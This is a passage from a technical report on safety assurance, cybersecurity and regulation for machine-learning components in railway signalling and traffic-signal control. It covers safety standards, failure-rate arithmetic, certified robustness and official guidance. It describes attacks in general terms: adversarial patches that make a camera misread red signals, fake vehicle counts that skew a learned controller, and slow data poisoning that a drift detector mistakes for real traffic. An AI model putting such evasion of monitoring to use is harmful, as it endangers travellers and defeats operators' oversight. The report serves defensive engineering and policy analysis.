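AI could help an attacker find and exploit ordinary weaknesses like these more quickly. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One imitated a company network and required 32 steps, of which the best run completed 22. The other included an industrial control system and required seven steps, of which the most recent models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4. The newest model in the study dates from February 2026, so later models may do considerably better. Even a complete success would not transfer directly to signalling, because the ranges had no active defenders and a simulated industrial control system differs from an interlocking, which has its own proprietary equipment, separate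 safety logic and staff who can stop trains. Many signalling systems also keep control equipment apart from office computers, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach the control network. The results are more relevant to railway offices and suppliers' cloud platforms, where the computers resemble those in the company range.

Criminals already attack that side constantly. ITPro's *‘Hacking groups have the transport network firmly in their sights’* (2026) reports that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, blocked 7.1 million malicious emails between December 2025 and March 2026. The article equates this to more than 800,000 attacks a day, but 7.1 million over four months is about 59,000 a day. Many were ordinary spam, and only 1,412 carried malware. The count measures how much unwanted email is sent to a large organisation and is little evidence of the risk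 to signals.

Successful attacks on office systems have still been expensive. An intrusion at Transport for London forced all 28,000 employees to go to an office to reset their passwords and reportedly cost £29 million. In 2024, an attack on the Wi-Fi at Network Rail stations, probably through the contractor that managed it, showed passengers messages about terrorism. Neither attack is reported to have affected signalling. An agency that buys signal-timing advice from an outside supplier also depends on a contractor, but a compromise of that service could influence the signals.

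### No learned model among the known targets

None of these attackers appears to have chosen a target because it used machine learning, and none is known to have fed false data to a learned controller or altered a model's training. This is only modestly reassuring, because few learned controllers set signal timings in service and there has been little to attack. The attacks that become public are also the conspicuous ones, which somebody investigates because trains stop or a crossing imitates a billionaire's voice. If fake vehicles gave one road a few extra seconds of green each cycle, drivers on other roads would probably attribute the delay to ordinary traffic.

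An agency could easily misread such an attack even if it looked at the figures. At Cologne, the average wait on the attacker's own road fell. The Dutch investigators could collect the pipes as physical evidence, but an agency that had not kept the original sensor readings and the model's decisions might be unable to tell afterwards whether the controller had received false data or made poor choices.

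Most of the weaknesses were ordinary, and an attacker didn't need to understand neural networks to exploit them. Systems in Michigan in 2014 and Denver in 2026 used default passwords. The Polish radio, the American brake link and the Dutch priority system all accepted messages without adequately checking who had sent them. For most agencies, changing passwords and replacing old radio links would probably prevent more harm in the next few years than any defence designed for learned models, although an agency that installs such a model will eventually need both.

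The effect of false data also depends on what it reports. Track circuits mostly fail towards "occupied", so the Dutch saboteurs could stop trains but would have had far more difficulty sending one into another. Road detectors have no comparable safe direction. A false report of waiting cars gives one road a green light and keeps another at red, and a false report of an empty road does much the same in reverse. Engineers therefore have to rely on limits in the controller and on the conflict monitor.

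## How safety engineers try to show that a learned component is acceptable

Before a new signalling system can enter service on a railway, its supplier must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. People who did not design the system must accept this argument, and good test results alone are not enough. Suppliers have long written safety cases for interlockings, but they have no agreed way to write one for a learned component that performs a safety function. The possibility of an attack also weakens some of the evidence they would most like to use.

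### The railway standards

Three European standards cover different parts of this work. EN 50126 sets out a twelve-stage life cycle in which engineers identify hazards and decide how much risk is tolerable. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and the safety case, and EN 50716 covers software. The latest edition of EN 50129 is *Railway Application* (2026), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards.

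EN 50129 requires a supplier to show that it managed quality and safety properly, and to explain in a technical safety report how the design remains safe when parts fail. The supplier also lists the conditions that the railway must meet for the argument to hold. A generic safety case can cover a product, and a specific one covers each installation. For an interlocking, the generic case would show that the logic never permits conflicting routes, and the specific case would show that engineers entered the station's track layout correctly.

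A camera that reads signals is harder to divide in this way, because its performance depends on the curves, backgrounds and signal types along the line. H and colleagues argue that engineers should analyse the safety of autonomous trains route by route, much as drivers must learn a route before driving it. This suits railways because the track and signals stay in place, but a supplier would have to repeat much of the work for every line.

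CENELEC's software standard EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), replaced EN 50128. According to Picard and colleagues, EN 50128 mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to forecast and correct faults and to plan maintenance. It did so only for software with the least demanding safety level. EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning among its software techniques. For software below SIL 1, the Estonian standards body EVS (2026) shows the entry as a dash, which in these tables means no recommendation for or against.

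CENELEC's draft amendment *Railway Applications* (2026) was open for comment until 26 June 2026. It adds guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. The guidance will probably help engineers who use such tools to write or test conventional software more than those who want approval for a learned signal reader.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Engineers choose a SIL according to how often a function may fail dangerously. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, door control is at SIL 3, one level below the interlocking. The limits in the second column of this table come from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. The other columns show how much failure-free running is needed to demonstrate each limit, assuming 1,000 trains each run 5,000 hours a year.

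| Level | Dangerous failures per hour and function | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 weeks |
| SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7 months |
| SIL 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 6 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 60 years |

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence, the trial must be so long that a system failing at the rate λ would get through it without a failure only 5 per cent of the time:

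e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ

If λ is 10⁻⁸ per hour, T is 300 million hours. A single dangerous failure during the trial would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours, which would take the same fleet 95 years.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every dangerous failure and that the operating conditions and software do not change. If a supplier retrained the model every month, the 1,000 trains would accumulate only about 417,000 hours with each version, which is enough for SIL 1 but no higher level.

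Engineers don't wait 60 years to accept a conventional interlocking either. They calculate how often its hardware will fail from the known failure rates of the parts. Software faults are systematic, meaning they come from design mistakes and recur under the same conditions. For these faults, the standards specify techniques for each SIL, such as independent review and formal proof, and assessors largely accept proper use of the techniques as evidence.

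Many of those techniques do not work on a neural network. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. A network runs almost the same instructions for every image, so a single test could reach full coverage and show hardly anything about how the network will handle the next image. Engineers therefore have to rely much more on statistics, which take far too long to collect at the higher levels.

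### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Even 300 million failure-free hours would be weak evidence that a system can withstand an attack, because a failure rate is an average over the inputs the system happens to receive. Suppose a camera passes 20 signals an hour and misreads one in ten billion as green. That is two dangerous failures in a billion hours, which meets SIL 4. But if an attacker designs a patch that causes the misreading and puts it on just one signal, every train that passes may misread that signal, and even an accurate test record would not reflect that risk.

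Picard and colleagues call a data sample representative if its key features have the same distribution as in the real population. Attacks are so rare that a representative sample would contain practically none, so testers need a separate set of hostile cases. They have no natural frequency for weighting those cases.

A formal proof covers every possible input. If engineers have proved that an interlocking never grants conflicting routes, the proof applies to malicious requests as well as honest ones, provided that the track data is correct and the installed software is the version they proved. This is a strong reason to keep the final decision in conventional equipment.

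### Keeping learning outside the safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469, gives the most developed guidance on showing that a learned component is acceptable. This technical report from two international standards bodies classifies AI by its role in a system. The examples in the last column do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
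|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions in a safety-related system | Camera that reads signals on a line without train protection |
| A2 | Belongs to a safety-related system but does not make its decisions | Fault diagnosis inside an interlocking |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | Tool that drafts interlocking software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Train dispatcher whose choices change how often train protection has to intervene |
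| D | Separated well enough to have no effect on it | Delay forecasts for a passenger display |

The second part of the classification sorts technology into three classes by how far engineers can justify it. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. They cover only part of the problem for class II, but engineers can add other methods. No known methods reduce the risk enough for class III, so ISO/IEC offers it a route to approval only at level D. Deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III, even if the software libraries that run them are in class I. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in service.

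A signal-timing controller that can send a queue back over a level crossing belongs at level C rather than level D, because it affects safety indirectly even though a conflict monitor acts after it. The threat analysis may need to come before the classification, because an engineer who considered only random faults, and not an attacker, might dismiss such a queue as too unlikely.

ISO/IEC is developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report. The first part will contain requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body. BSI, the British standards body, says the series also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Comments on the committee draft of the third part, which contains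 examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for that part, *Artificial intelligence*.

### Supervision by conventional equipment

Where a learned component cannot stay outside the safety function, a conventional supervisor can greatly reduce what engineers have to prove about it. Suppose a railway tolerates 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, a train meets one red signal an hour, and conventional train protection fails to stop it once in 10,000 times. The camera may then misread one red signal in 10,000, because

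1 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻⁸

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the camera is better than that, engineers would need about 30,000 approaches to red signals without a misreading. With 1,000 trains running, this would take 30 hours instead of 60 years. The approaches would have to vary, since 30,000 views of the same signal in sunshine would show very little about how the camera performs in fog.

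The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If the camera and the train protection used the same faulty map, both could fail together, and the real failure rate would be much higher. EN 50129 therefore requires engineers to examine common causes of failure. If an attacker's patch makes the camera wrong every time, the chance of a dangerous failure at each red signal there rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. The train protection alone would still stop most trains.

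The supervisor also needs its own analysis. In the shunting-yard simulations, adding a checker to a shield made more runs dangerous. An old precedent is Elektra, an electronic interlocking described in a 1991 paper. It had a "safety bag", an expert system that checked decisions against human-written rules. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite it as a model that is interpretable by design. They consider such models the only safe basis at present for a trustworthy explanation.

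Methods that explain a neural network after training only approximate how it reaches its decisions, and some can mislead when inputs are correlated. The Cologne controller's inputs include queue length and waiting time, which usually rise together, so an explanation might attribute a decision to queue length when the network had mainly responded to waiting time.

### Stating the operating conditions

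An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification published in May 2025, applies the idea to railways. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate the idea with a camera that inspects welds. Experts specified the acceptable brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a shift of up to five millimetres in the picture.

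The operating domain of a system that reads railway signals could specify visibility, distance, lens condition and the types of signal on the line. The system would need to detect when it had left those conditions, and the railway would need a safe response, such as slowing the train and asking the signaller for instructions. Stopping every train in light rain would be safe, but it would disrupt service too much for the system to be useful.

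H and colleagues prefer to start with an operational domain model, which describes the hazards that any system can expect on a route. A design domain describes the hazards that a particular system can handle. Comparing the two would show a railway which hazards on its line a camera cannot yet handle. If a route has a tunnel and the camera's domain excludes darkness, somebody must provide another way to read the signals there.

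These limits protect against ordinary surprises better than against attacks. An adversarial patch can work in clear daylight with a clean lens, and twenty fake cars in a lane can look like normal busy morning traffic. The system would pass its domain checks while acting on false information. Engineers could add a requirement that the data be authentic, but they would still need a way to check it, and the image or vehicle count alone does not provide one.

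### Certified robustness

For many neural networks, the nearest equivalent of a proof is certified robustness, the guarantee that the answer stays the same if the input changes by less than a limit, c. One way to obtain c is to build the network so that its scores cannot change too steeply. If s(x) is the list of scores for an input x, δ is the change to the input, and the bars measure size, then

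‖s(x + δ) − s(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖

where K is a fixed number called the Lipschitz constant. If the highest score leads the next by m, the certified limit is

c = m / 2K

Suppose K is 1 and an image scores 0.9 for red and 0.3 for green. A change of size 0.2 can lower the red score to 0.7 at worst and raise the green score to 0.5 at most, so red still scores higher. Red's original lead is 0.6, which gives a certified limit of 0.3. If a search for attacks finds a change of size 0.5 that makes the answer green, the true limit for that image is between 0.3 and 0.5.

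Randomised smoothing also calculates the limit, but guarantees it only with a stated probability. Formal verification can give a firmer guarantee but needs much more computing time.

None of these methods proves that the original answer was right. A network that reads a red signal as green can have a certificate for that wrong answer. Each certificate also covers only the input it was calculated for. A replaced video feed or a backdoor trigger, such as a patch, may change the input by more than the certified limit.

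The method is even less suitable for signal timing. A tiny change to an image's pixels should not affect a network's output, but a change in a vehicle count may reflect real traffic. Adding twenty fake vehicles in each of two lanes is a change of about 28 by the usual measure of distance, the square root of 20² + 20². If a Cologne controller had a certificate that large for a particular decision, those fake vehicles could not change the decision, but neither could forty real cars arriving in the same lanes. Training can't resolve this conflict, because the controller receives identical numbers in both cases. Engineers need a second source of information about the cars.

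### An argument from hazard to model

Separate test results form a safety case only when someone connects them to a hazard. The University of York's method for doing this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) lists its six stages, which could work as follows for a camera that reads signals.

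| Stage | What engineers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Identify the hazard, a train passing a red signal, and the camera's part in it |
| Safety requirements | Require fewer than one misread red in 10,000 within the stated conditions |
| Data management | Show that the images cover those conditions and have correct labels |
| Model training | Record and justify how they trained the model |
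| Model verification | Test it on images that took no part in training |
| Deployment | Check that it still meets the requirement on the train |

The data stage is especially important because, as Picard and colleagues point out, a training set can serve as part or all of the specification. An engineer can check a complete list of the signals in a conventional interlocking's area, but no list could contain every possible picture of those signals. Picard and colleagues propose written rules for building a dataset, requirements for the particular dataset, and a plan for verifying it. They also warn against mixing training and test data, which can easily happen when the images come from video. If neighbouring frames go into different sets, the model will be tested on pictures nearly identical to those it was trained on.

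Security evidence fits naturally into AMLAS, even though an adversarial patch or a poisoned dataset is not an ordinary fault. At the data stage, engineers could record who supplied and altered the images, and at verification they could include hostile tests. But Zeller and colleagues note that the method covers only the machine-learning model, not its integration into the engineering of the whole system. Even a perfect argument for the model would not prevent an intruder from replacing the model file after approval.

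The available guidance also fits models that read signals better than controllers that learn by trial and error. Delseny and colleagues limited their work on certification to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, which they called a reasonable first step. They also excluded cybersecurity. Their work therefore doesn't cover the Cologne controller or attacks on models of any kind.

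### Drift and updates

Data drift is a significant difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in service. It can occur when a railway installs brighter signal lamps or when vegetation grows around old ones. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, drift is often detectable but expensive to deal with, because engineers may have to revise the stated operating conditions, retrain the model and validate it again.

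Zeller and colleagues at Siemens propose a process that would make such updates routine. They developed it in safe.trAIn, a project on driverless regional trains. Software first tests each new model by itself, then in a simulation of the whole system, and then with the real hardware. On the test track, the model first runs in shadow mode, receiving real data without controlling the train. It operates the controls only in later tests. All the results go into the safety case, which an independent assessor reviews before release.

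The need for that assessor limits how fast the process can run. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a future in which software continuously assesses and validates a model in service without human intervention. Such software could find problems sooner, but an attacker who gained control of it could approve a harmful model. This approach would also be hard to reconcile with independent assessment unless a person still approved each release.

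Monitoring is also weak against a patient attacker, who might add fake vehicles to the data slowly over several weeks. A drift detector may mistake them for a real change in traffic, and retraining on recent data would then poison the next version of the model. Before retraining, engineers need to find out why the data changed, which they cannot do just by comparing two datasets.

### Where security enters

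EN 50129 covers cybersecurity only where it affects functional safety and leaves the detailed requirements to other standards, mainly the IEC 62443 series for industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, engineers divide a system into zones and control the connections between them. The series grades protection from 1 to 4, according to the skill and resources of the attacker it should withstand. These grades resemble SILs but are not based on failure rates, because engineers cannot estimate the rate of deliberate attacks as they can estimate how often a relay will fail.

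Alstom's *Towards the first railway cybersecurity international standard* argues that IEC 62443 lacks a proven record with mixed distributed systems such as railways. CLC/TS 50701 adapts IEC 62443 to railways, and a planned international standard, IEC 63452, will build on CLC/TS 50701. The planned standard aims to ensure that deliberate attacks cannot compromise the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of railway systems, according to DIN's *Railway applications* (2026).

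IEC 63452 is late. Benoliel (2023) told a conference that the target for publication was July 2025. According to IEC's catalogue entry, *Railway applications*, the draft was approved in November 2025 to proceed to a final draft. DIN still listed the German version as a draft in July 2026, and IEC and CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2025) lists the European version as unpublished, with a publication date of 15 February 2027.

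The planned standard will help engineers coordinate security work with the EN 50126 life cycle, but BSI notes that it will set no requirements for the safety case. EN 50129 sets no requirements for running a security programme. With these requirements kept separate, engineers could easily miss tampered training data, because the security team may protect the computers without knowing which images matter, and the safety team may test the images without considering who could have altered them.

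### When a security patch reopens an approval

Security engineers want to patch a weakness as soon as they discover it, but safety engineers want evidence that the patch has not created a new hazard. Zeller and colleagues write that railways update safety-critical software only every several months or years because re-assessment takes so long. If a supplier produced a patch in two weeks and re-approval took nine months, the railway would have to keep running software with a known weakness while it waited, install the unapproved patch, or take the system out of service.

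The caution is reasonable, because a hurried change to an interlocking could do more damage than the weakness it was meant to fix, especially if an attacker would first have to get through several other barriers. The June 2026 radio failure in Germany followed planned maintenance.

Designers can reduce the conflict by putting protections that need frequent updates, such as firewalls and login systems, in separate equipment. The railway can then patch a firewall without changing the interlocking logic, although it still has to check that the firewall passes safety messages correctly and on time. When only part of a system is modified, CENELEC also allows that part to follow the new edition of EN 50129 while the rest follows the old one.

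The effects of a change are harder to isolate in a learned component than in conventional software. A conventional software update might change ten lines, and an engineer can trace which functions use them. Retraining a network to resist a new kind of adversarial patch on a signal can change every weight in the network, including those that helped it read ordinary signals correctly, so the supplier would have to repeat the tests for the whole model. It may be quicker to leave the model alone and add a conventional check, or to restrict the operating conditions until a new version is approved.

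The two disciplines can also disagree about what a system should do when it cannot verify a message. Rejecting every emergency stop command that lacks a valid signature would have blocked the false commands to Polish trains, but an expired certificate could then block a real emergency call. Engineers have to decide this for each function. As with the sign checker in the shunting yard, it may be best to check permission to proceed more strictly than orders to stop.

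A published attack can weaken a safety case even when nobody has changed the system. If researchers found a cheap patch that deceived a certain type of camera, the claim that such an attack was too difficult would become false, even though the earlier test results would remain true. A railway therefore needs to review security assumptions regularly, not only when it installs an update.

### What road signals have in place of SIL practice

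Road agencies mostly rely on product standards, equipment tests and the judgement of traffic engineers. In the United States, the electrical manufacturers' standard NEMA TS 2 specifies what a malfunction management unit must detect and how quickly it must respond. Europe has comparable standards for signal controllers, including EN 12675 on functional safety. Technicians test the monitors, engineers approve the timings, and staff watch the junction after a change. Agencies do not normally have to show a failure rate or write a safety case for the timing software.

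That approach is reasonable for a fixed-time plan, because the limits are short enough to read and the monitor checks for the most dangerous outcome. It leaves more uncertainty with a learned controller, because an engineer cannot read its choices in advance. ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limitations of automated functions, gives car manufacturers some guidance that applies to AI, but the standard is for road vehicles, not traffic signals.

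Road signals have one statistical advantage over trains. A thousand junctions operate for almost 8.8 million hours a year, so they could accumulate the failure-free hours needed for a SIL 2 claim in about four months. But engineers could combine these hours only if every junction used the same model under similar conditions, and someone would have to record dangerous timing decisions, which a malfunction management unit does not detect.

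A city could still borrow the useful parts of railway practice. It could require the supplier to state the hazards and operating conditions, show which limits are enforced outside the learned software, and test those limits with false data. It could also require a new assessment whenever the supplier changes the model. If the learned controller only chooses among permitted phases, the supplier's document might be fairly short, since the most important evidence would concern the conventional controller and the monitor.

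## What official guidance and law require of operators

American and Canadian road agencies have plenty of advice on protecting signal systems, but apparently no binding duty to test a machine-learning signal controller against false data. American railways that the government considers high-risk are legally required to protect their computers, and this requirement would probably extend to a dispatching system that uses machine learning. The European Union has gone furthest, with a law that explicitly covers attacks on the model itself, but the law's duties for road traffic systems start only in December 2027 and may not cover many signal controllers.

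### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The most detailed official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency wrote with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It deals mainly with machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators can also apply it to conventional automation. The agencies list the automated flow of vehicle traffic among the physical systems that can harm people.

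Their four principles are to understand the particular risks of AI, have a good reason for using it in operational technology, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Under the second principle, operators should first consider whether an established technology already meets the need. For example, a city with badly timed signals might need only new detectors and well-tuned actuated control.

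The agencies sort examples of AI use by the Purdue Model, which divides an industrial network into levels, from field devices up to office computers. The last column below gives approximate equivalents in signalling and does not come from the agencies.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use | Rough equivalent in signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models | Wire loops, track circuits |
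| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | Signal controller in its cabinet |
| 2 | Local supervision | Early warning of equipment faults | Software that supervises one area |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators | Traffic management system |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models, AI agents and data analysis | Planning office |

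None of these examples continuously decides what the equipment does next, as the Cologne controller did, though load balancing comes closest. The guidance's worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance, and the stated risk is replacing equipment too early. Staff have weeks to question such a prediction, but they don't have that long to question a controller's choice of signal phase.

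CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in decisions. A controller that chooses a phase every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day at one junction, so nobody could approve each one. The agencies recognise that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice, and suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or particular changes of state to trigger human intervention. A city could follow this advice by letting the controller choose phases within fixed limits and alerting staff when, for example, one road has had most of the green time for ten minutes.

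The advice is unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. This clearly rules out using a language model to replace an interlocking. Whether it rules out a language model that chooses among permitted signal phases is less clear, since the supplier could argue that the conflict monitor makes the safety decision. That argument would be weak at a junction where a long queue can reach a level crossing.

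#### Failsafe mechanisms

In the guidance's section on failsafe mechanisms, the agencies state that adding AI always creates new ways for the whole system to fail. They advise operators to include these failures in their existing safety procedures and incident plans, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Elsewhere, they recommend that operators be able to return every process using AI to conventional automation or manual control, and that they set thresholds for doing so.

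They do not suggest values for those thresholds, which would be difficult in a document that also covers dams and water treatment. A road agency would have to decide how much delay justifies switching to a conventional plan and which plan to use. The Cologne results showed that a poor fixed plan can cause longer waits than the attack.

Under the guidance, operators should also record the AI's inputs and outputs, and log its actions under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish them from those of a person or another machine.

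The agencies advise operators to update models continuously with new operational data and to watch for data poisoning. These recommendations can conflict in signalling because retraining can let poisoned data into a model, so someone should check the new data before each update.

The guidance is voluntary. It ends with a statement that it creates no requirements and does not override existing law. The six companies named as contributors are BP and five suppliers of network or security technology, which may partly explain why the examples fit industrial plants better than road junctions.

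### Contracts

An operator can make much of this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The agencies recommend that operators demand the following information and controls:

- a description of the AI features in the product and of where the models are hosted
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program
- notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
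- a policy on whether the supplier may train models on the operator's data
- the ability to work on site, without a continuous connection to the supplier's cloud
- the operator's own control over when AI features are on or off

The last two would be especially useful for signals because they would let a city disconnect a compromised supplier and keep its junctions running on conventional control. CISA notes that the bill of materials has the same minimum contents for AI as for other software, so one that met only the minimum could name every software library in a signal controller without showing what traffic data the model learned from or what its reward contained. A city would have to ask for that information separately.

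The agencies also prefer that data flow out of the control network and that nothing outside have lasting access to that network. This approach, like the data diode tested in Michigan, works for services that only read data, but not for live control from a supplier's cloud.

A state that buys software for 2,500 signals probably has the bargaining power to get most of these terms, but a town spending $30,000 on one junction may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Shared contract wording would help the town, particularly if several states insisted on the same terms.

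### Road agencies in the United States and Canada

The federal government has started work that could lead to such wording. FHWA's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence* (2026), a flyer announcing the centre, invites members to help shape procurement resources, playbooks, trusted models and datasets, reference designs and training materials. It mentions neither signals nor security, and carries a notice that its contents are not binding. The centre could help cities that cannot afford their own specialists, but members have yet to help produce the materials the flyer describes.

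Guidance for conventional controllers is more specific. A 2023 security control set for American traffic signal controllers lists protective measures for agencies. Suppliers are bound by such a list only if a contract, a funding condition or a state rule requires it.

In the Florida project, Kourtellis and colleagues wrote specifications for controllers and a procedure for testing them. The specifications cover authentication, account access, additional services and general security. The procedure has six tests: a review of the documentation, a scan of the network services, a scan for known vulnerabilities, a test of whether the controller withstands excess network traffic, a check of authentication and a check of encryption. They designed the procedure for state laboratory staff who are not security specialists and left more demanding tests, such as those of the operating system, for later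 work.

These tests could find a weak login on a controller that runs learned software, but none of them checks how the controller responds to plausible false queues. A product could therefore pass all six and still give most of the green time to cars that do not exist. The team also tested a traffic camera, mainly through its web interface because they did not have physical access to a suitable one. The resulting recommendations cover the camera's security as a networked device, so they would help against someone who broke into the video link but not against someone who deceived the image recognition from the street.

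University researchers wrote the specifications, and their report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the state. Florida could make the specifications binding by requiring every controller it buys to meet them. The tests do not depend on how a controller chooses its timings, so an agency could adopt them now and add tests for false data later.

Canada takes a similar advisory approach. A Transport Canada briefing recommends that road operators assess their current security, map their systems, adopt established standards, test their incident plans and keep monitoring for new threats. A free self-assessment tool helps them set a security target suited to their risks. The briefing cites a 2024 cyberattack that paralysed the remote-controlled traffic lights in Hamilton, Ontario.

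The Canadian briefing mentions AI only as monitoring software for defenders. An operator could follow all five of the briefing's steps without asking how a learned controller reacts to false counts. Mapping data and its exposure, one of those steps, would at least show which outside sources influence the signals, if staff remembered to include the training data.

### Railways in the United States

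American railways have had binding security rules since the end of 2021. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue security directives to transport companies without prior public comment, but before 2021 it published only voluntary guidelines for surface transport. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), TSA did not track who followed them, and critics considered the voluntary approach unenforceable and uneven. A ransomware attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021 led TSA to issue mandatory directives, first to pipelines and then to railways.

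TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that the basic duties remain in force. A covered railway must appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate, report incidents to CISA within 72 hours of identifying them, and keep an incident response plan up to date. It also had to complete one vulnerability assessment, which existing railways have done. Since January 2026, a coordinator who is not a US citizen has had to belong to a trusted-traveller programme or a comparable vetting scheme.

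One series of directives imposes these duties on higher-risk freight railways. The other, which includes TSA's *SD 1582-21-01C* (2024), covers specified passenger railways and rail transit systems, which can include a city's metro.

#### The more demanding directive

A further series of directives, begun in October 2022, covers computer security in much more detail. TSA's *Security Directive 1580/82-2022-01C* (2024) expired in May 2025, but the 2026 notice describes the series' implementation and assessment plans as continuing duties. Later editions may differ in detail.

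The 2024 text applies to high-risk freight railways and to other freight and passenger railways that TSA selects. It defines a railway as a carrier on the general railway network, so a self-contained metro appears to fall outside this series even if the basic duties apply to it.

The directive's requirements depend on what counts as a critical cyber system, a term that includes any computer system or data whose compromise could disrupt operations. A machine-learning dispatcher that sets the order of trains would almost certainly qualify. Its training data could also qualify if tampering with it could disrupt trains. The directive does not mention AI. The railway first decides which systems to list, but TSA can require it to add a system.

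For each critical system, the railway must separate office networks from operational networks, control access, monitor for intrusions and install security patches according to risk. It remains responsible when an outside security company does part of the work. Positive train control, the American system of train protection, always counts as a critical system, but a railway may rely on existing locks and seals to protect the parts installed on locomotives.

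TSA's rule on patches partly accounts for the conflict between fast repairs and careful safety approval. If a railway can't patch operational equipment without severely reducing its ability to run trains, it may use other protections, but it has to describe them and give a timeline. A supplier waiting nine months for a safety assessment could therefore leave the old software running behind a stricter firewall. However, the rule doesn't mention pending safety approvals, so TSA would have to accept that a pending approval leads to a severe loss of operational capability.

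The railway must assess at least a third of its security measures each year and all of them within three years. If a supplier retrained a dispatching model every month, up to 36 versions could enter service in that time. After a new critical system enters permanent use, the railway also has 50 days to ask TSA to amend the railway's security plan. A new version of a model that the plan already covers would probably not trigger that duty.

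The directive therefore requires much more protection for the computers around a model than testing of the model itself. A railway could comply by having separate networks, strong logins and complete logs, even if its dispatching model still accepted a false report that an express was six minutes late. Outside testers might try feeding it such a report, since the assessment plan must include methods based on new threats, but the directive does not require this test.

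#### Rules that are still pending

TSA wants to replace the directives with a permanent regulation. Its November 2024 proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, would require certain railways and pipelines to have a cyber risk management programme. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would cover about 293 organisations, including 73 freight railways and 34 passenger railways and transit agencies. The organisations would have to evaluate their security every year, use independent assessors and report incidents within 24 hours instead of 72.

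The proposal was not final in June 2026, and a presidential order to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow it. Its estimated cost is $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year for each organisation. Costs would vary widely, because bus companies would have to do little more than report incidents.

A separate reporting rule would apply to far more organisations, about 316,000 across all critical sectors in CISA's proposed version. CISA sent the final text to the White House on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that it was still under review on 11 November. The final text will determine whether a city's signal department must report an attack, though any such duty would begin only after somebody had recognised the attack.

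### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. In the 2024 wording, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

A learned replacement for a conflict monitor would clearly qualify as a safety component. A controller that only chooses among permitted phases is a harder case. Its supplier could point out that conventional equipment prevents conflicting greens, and the Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure and are not needed for the infrastructure to function. But a malfunctioning controller can endanger people by causing traffic to queue back over a level crossing. Two cities could therefore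 have good reasons to classify the same software differently.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and allow effective human oversight. Where appropriate, the supplier must also secure the model against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make it fail. The requirements also cover feedback loops in systems that keep learning, which would be relevant to a controller retrained on traffic that its own decisions had shaped.

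The city using the system has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The supplier usually checks its own compliance in this category. Regulators can investigate later, but self-assessment is a much weaker check than the independent assessment that railways expect for safety equipment.

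#### A different route for railways

The Act lists the EU directive on railway interoperability among the sectoral laws that keep their own approval systems, so most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI in railway equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the directive.

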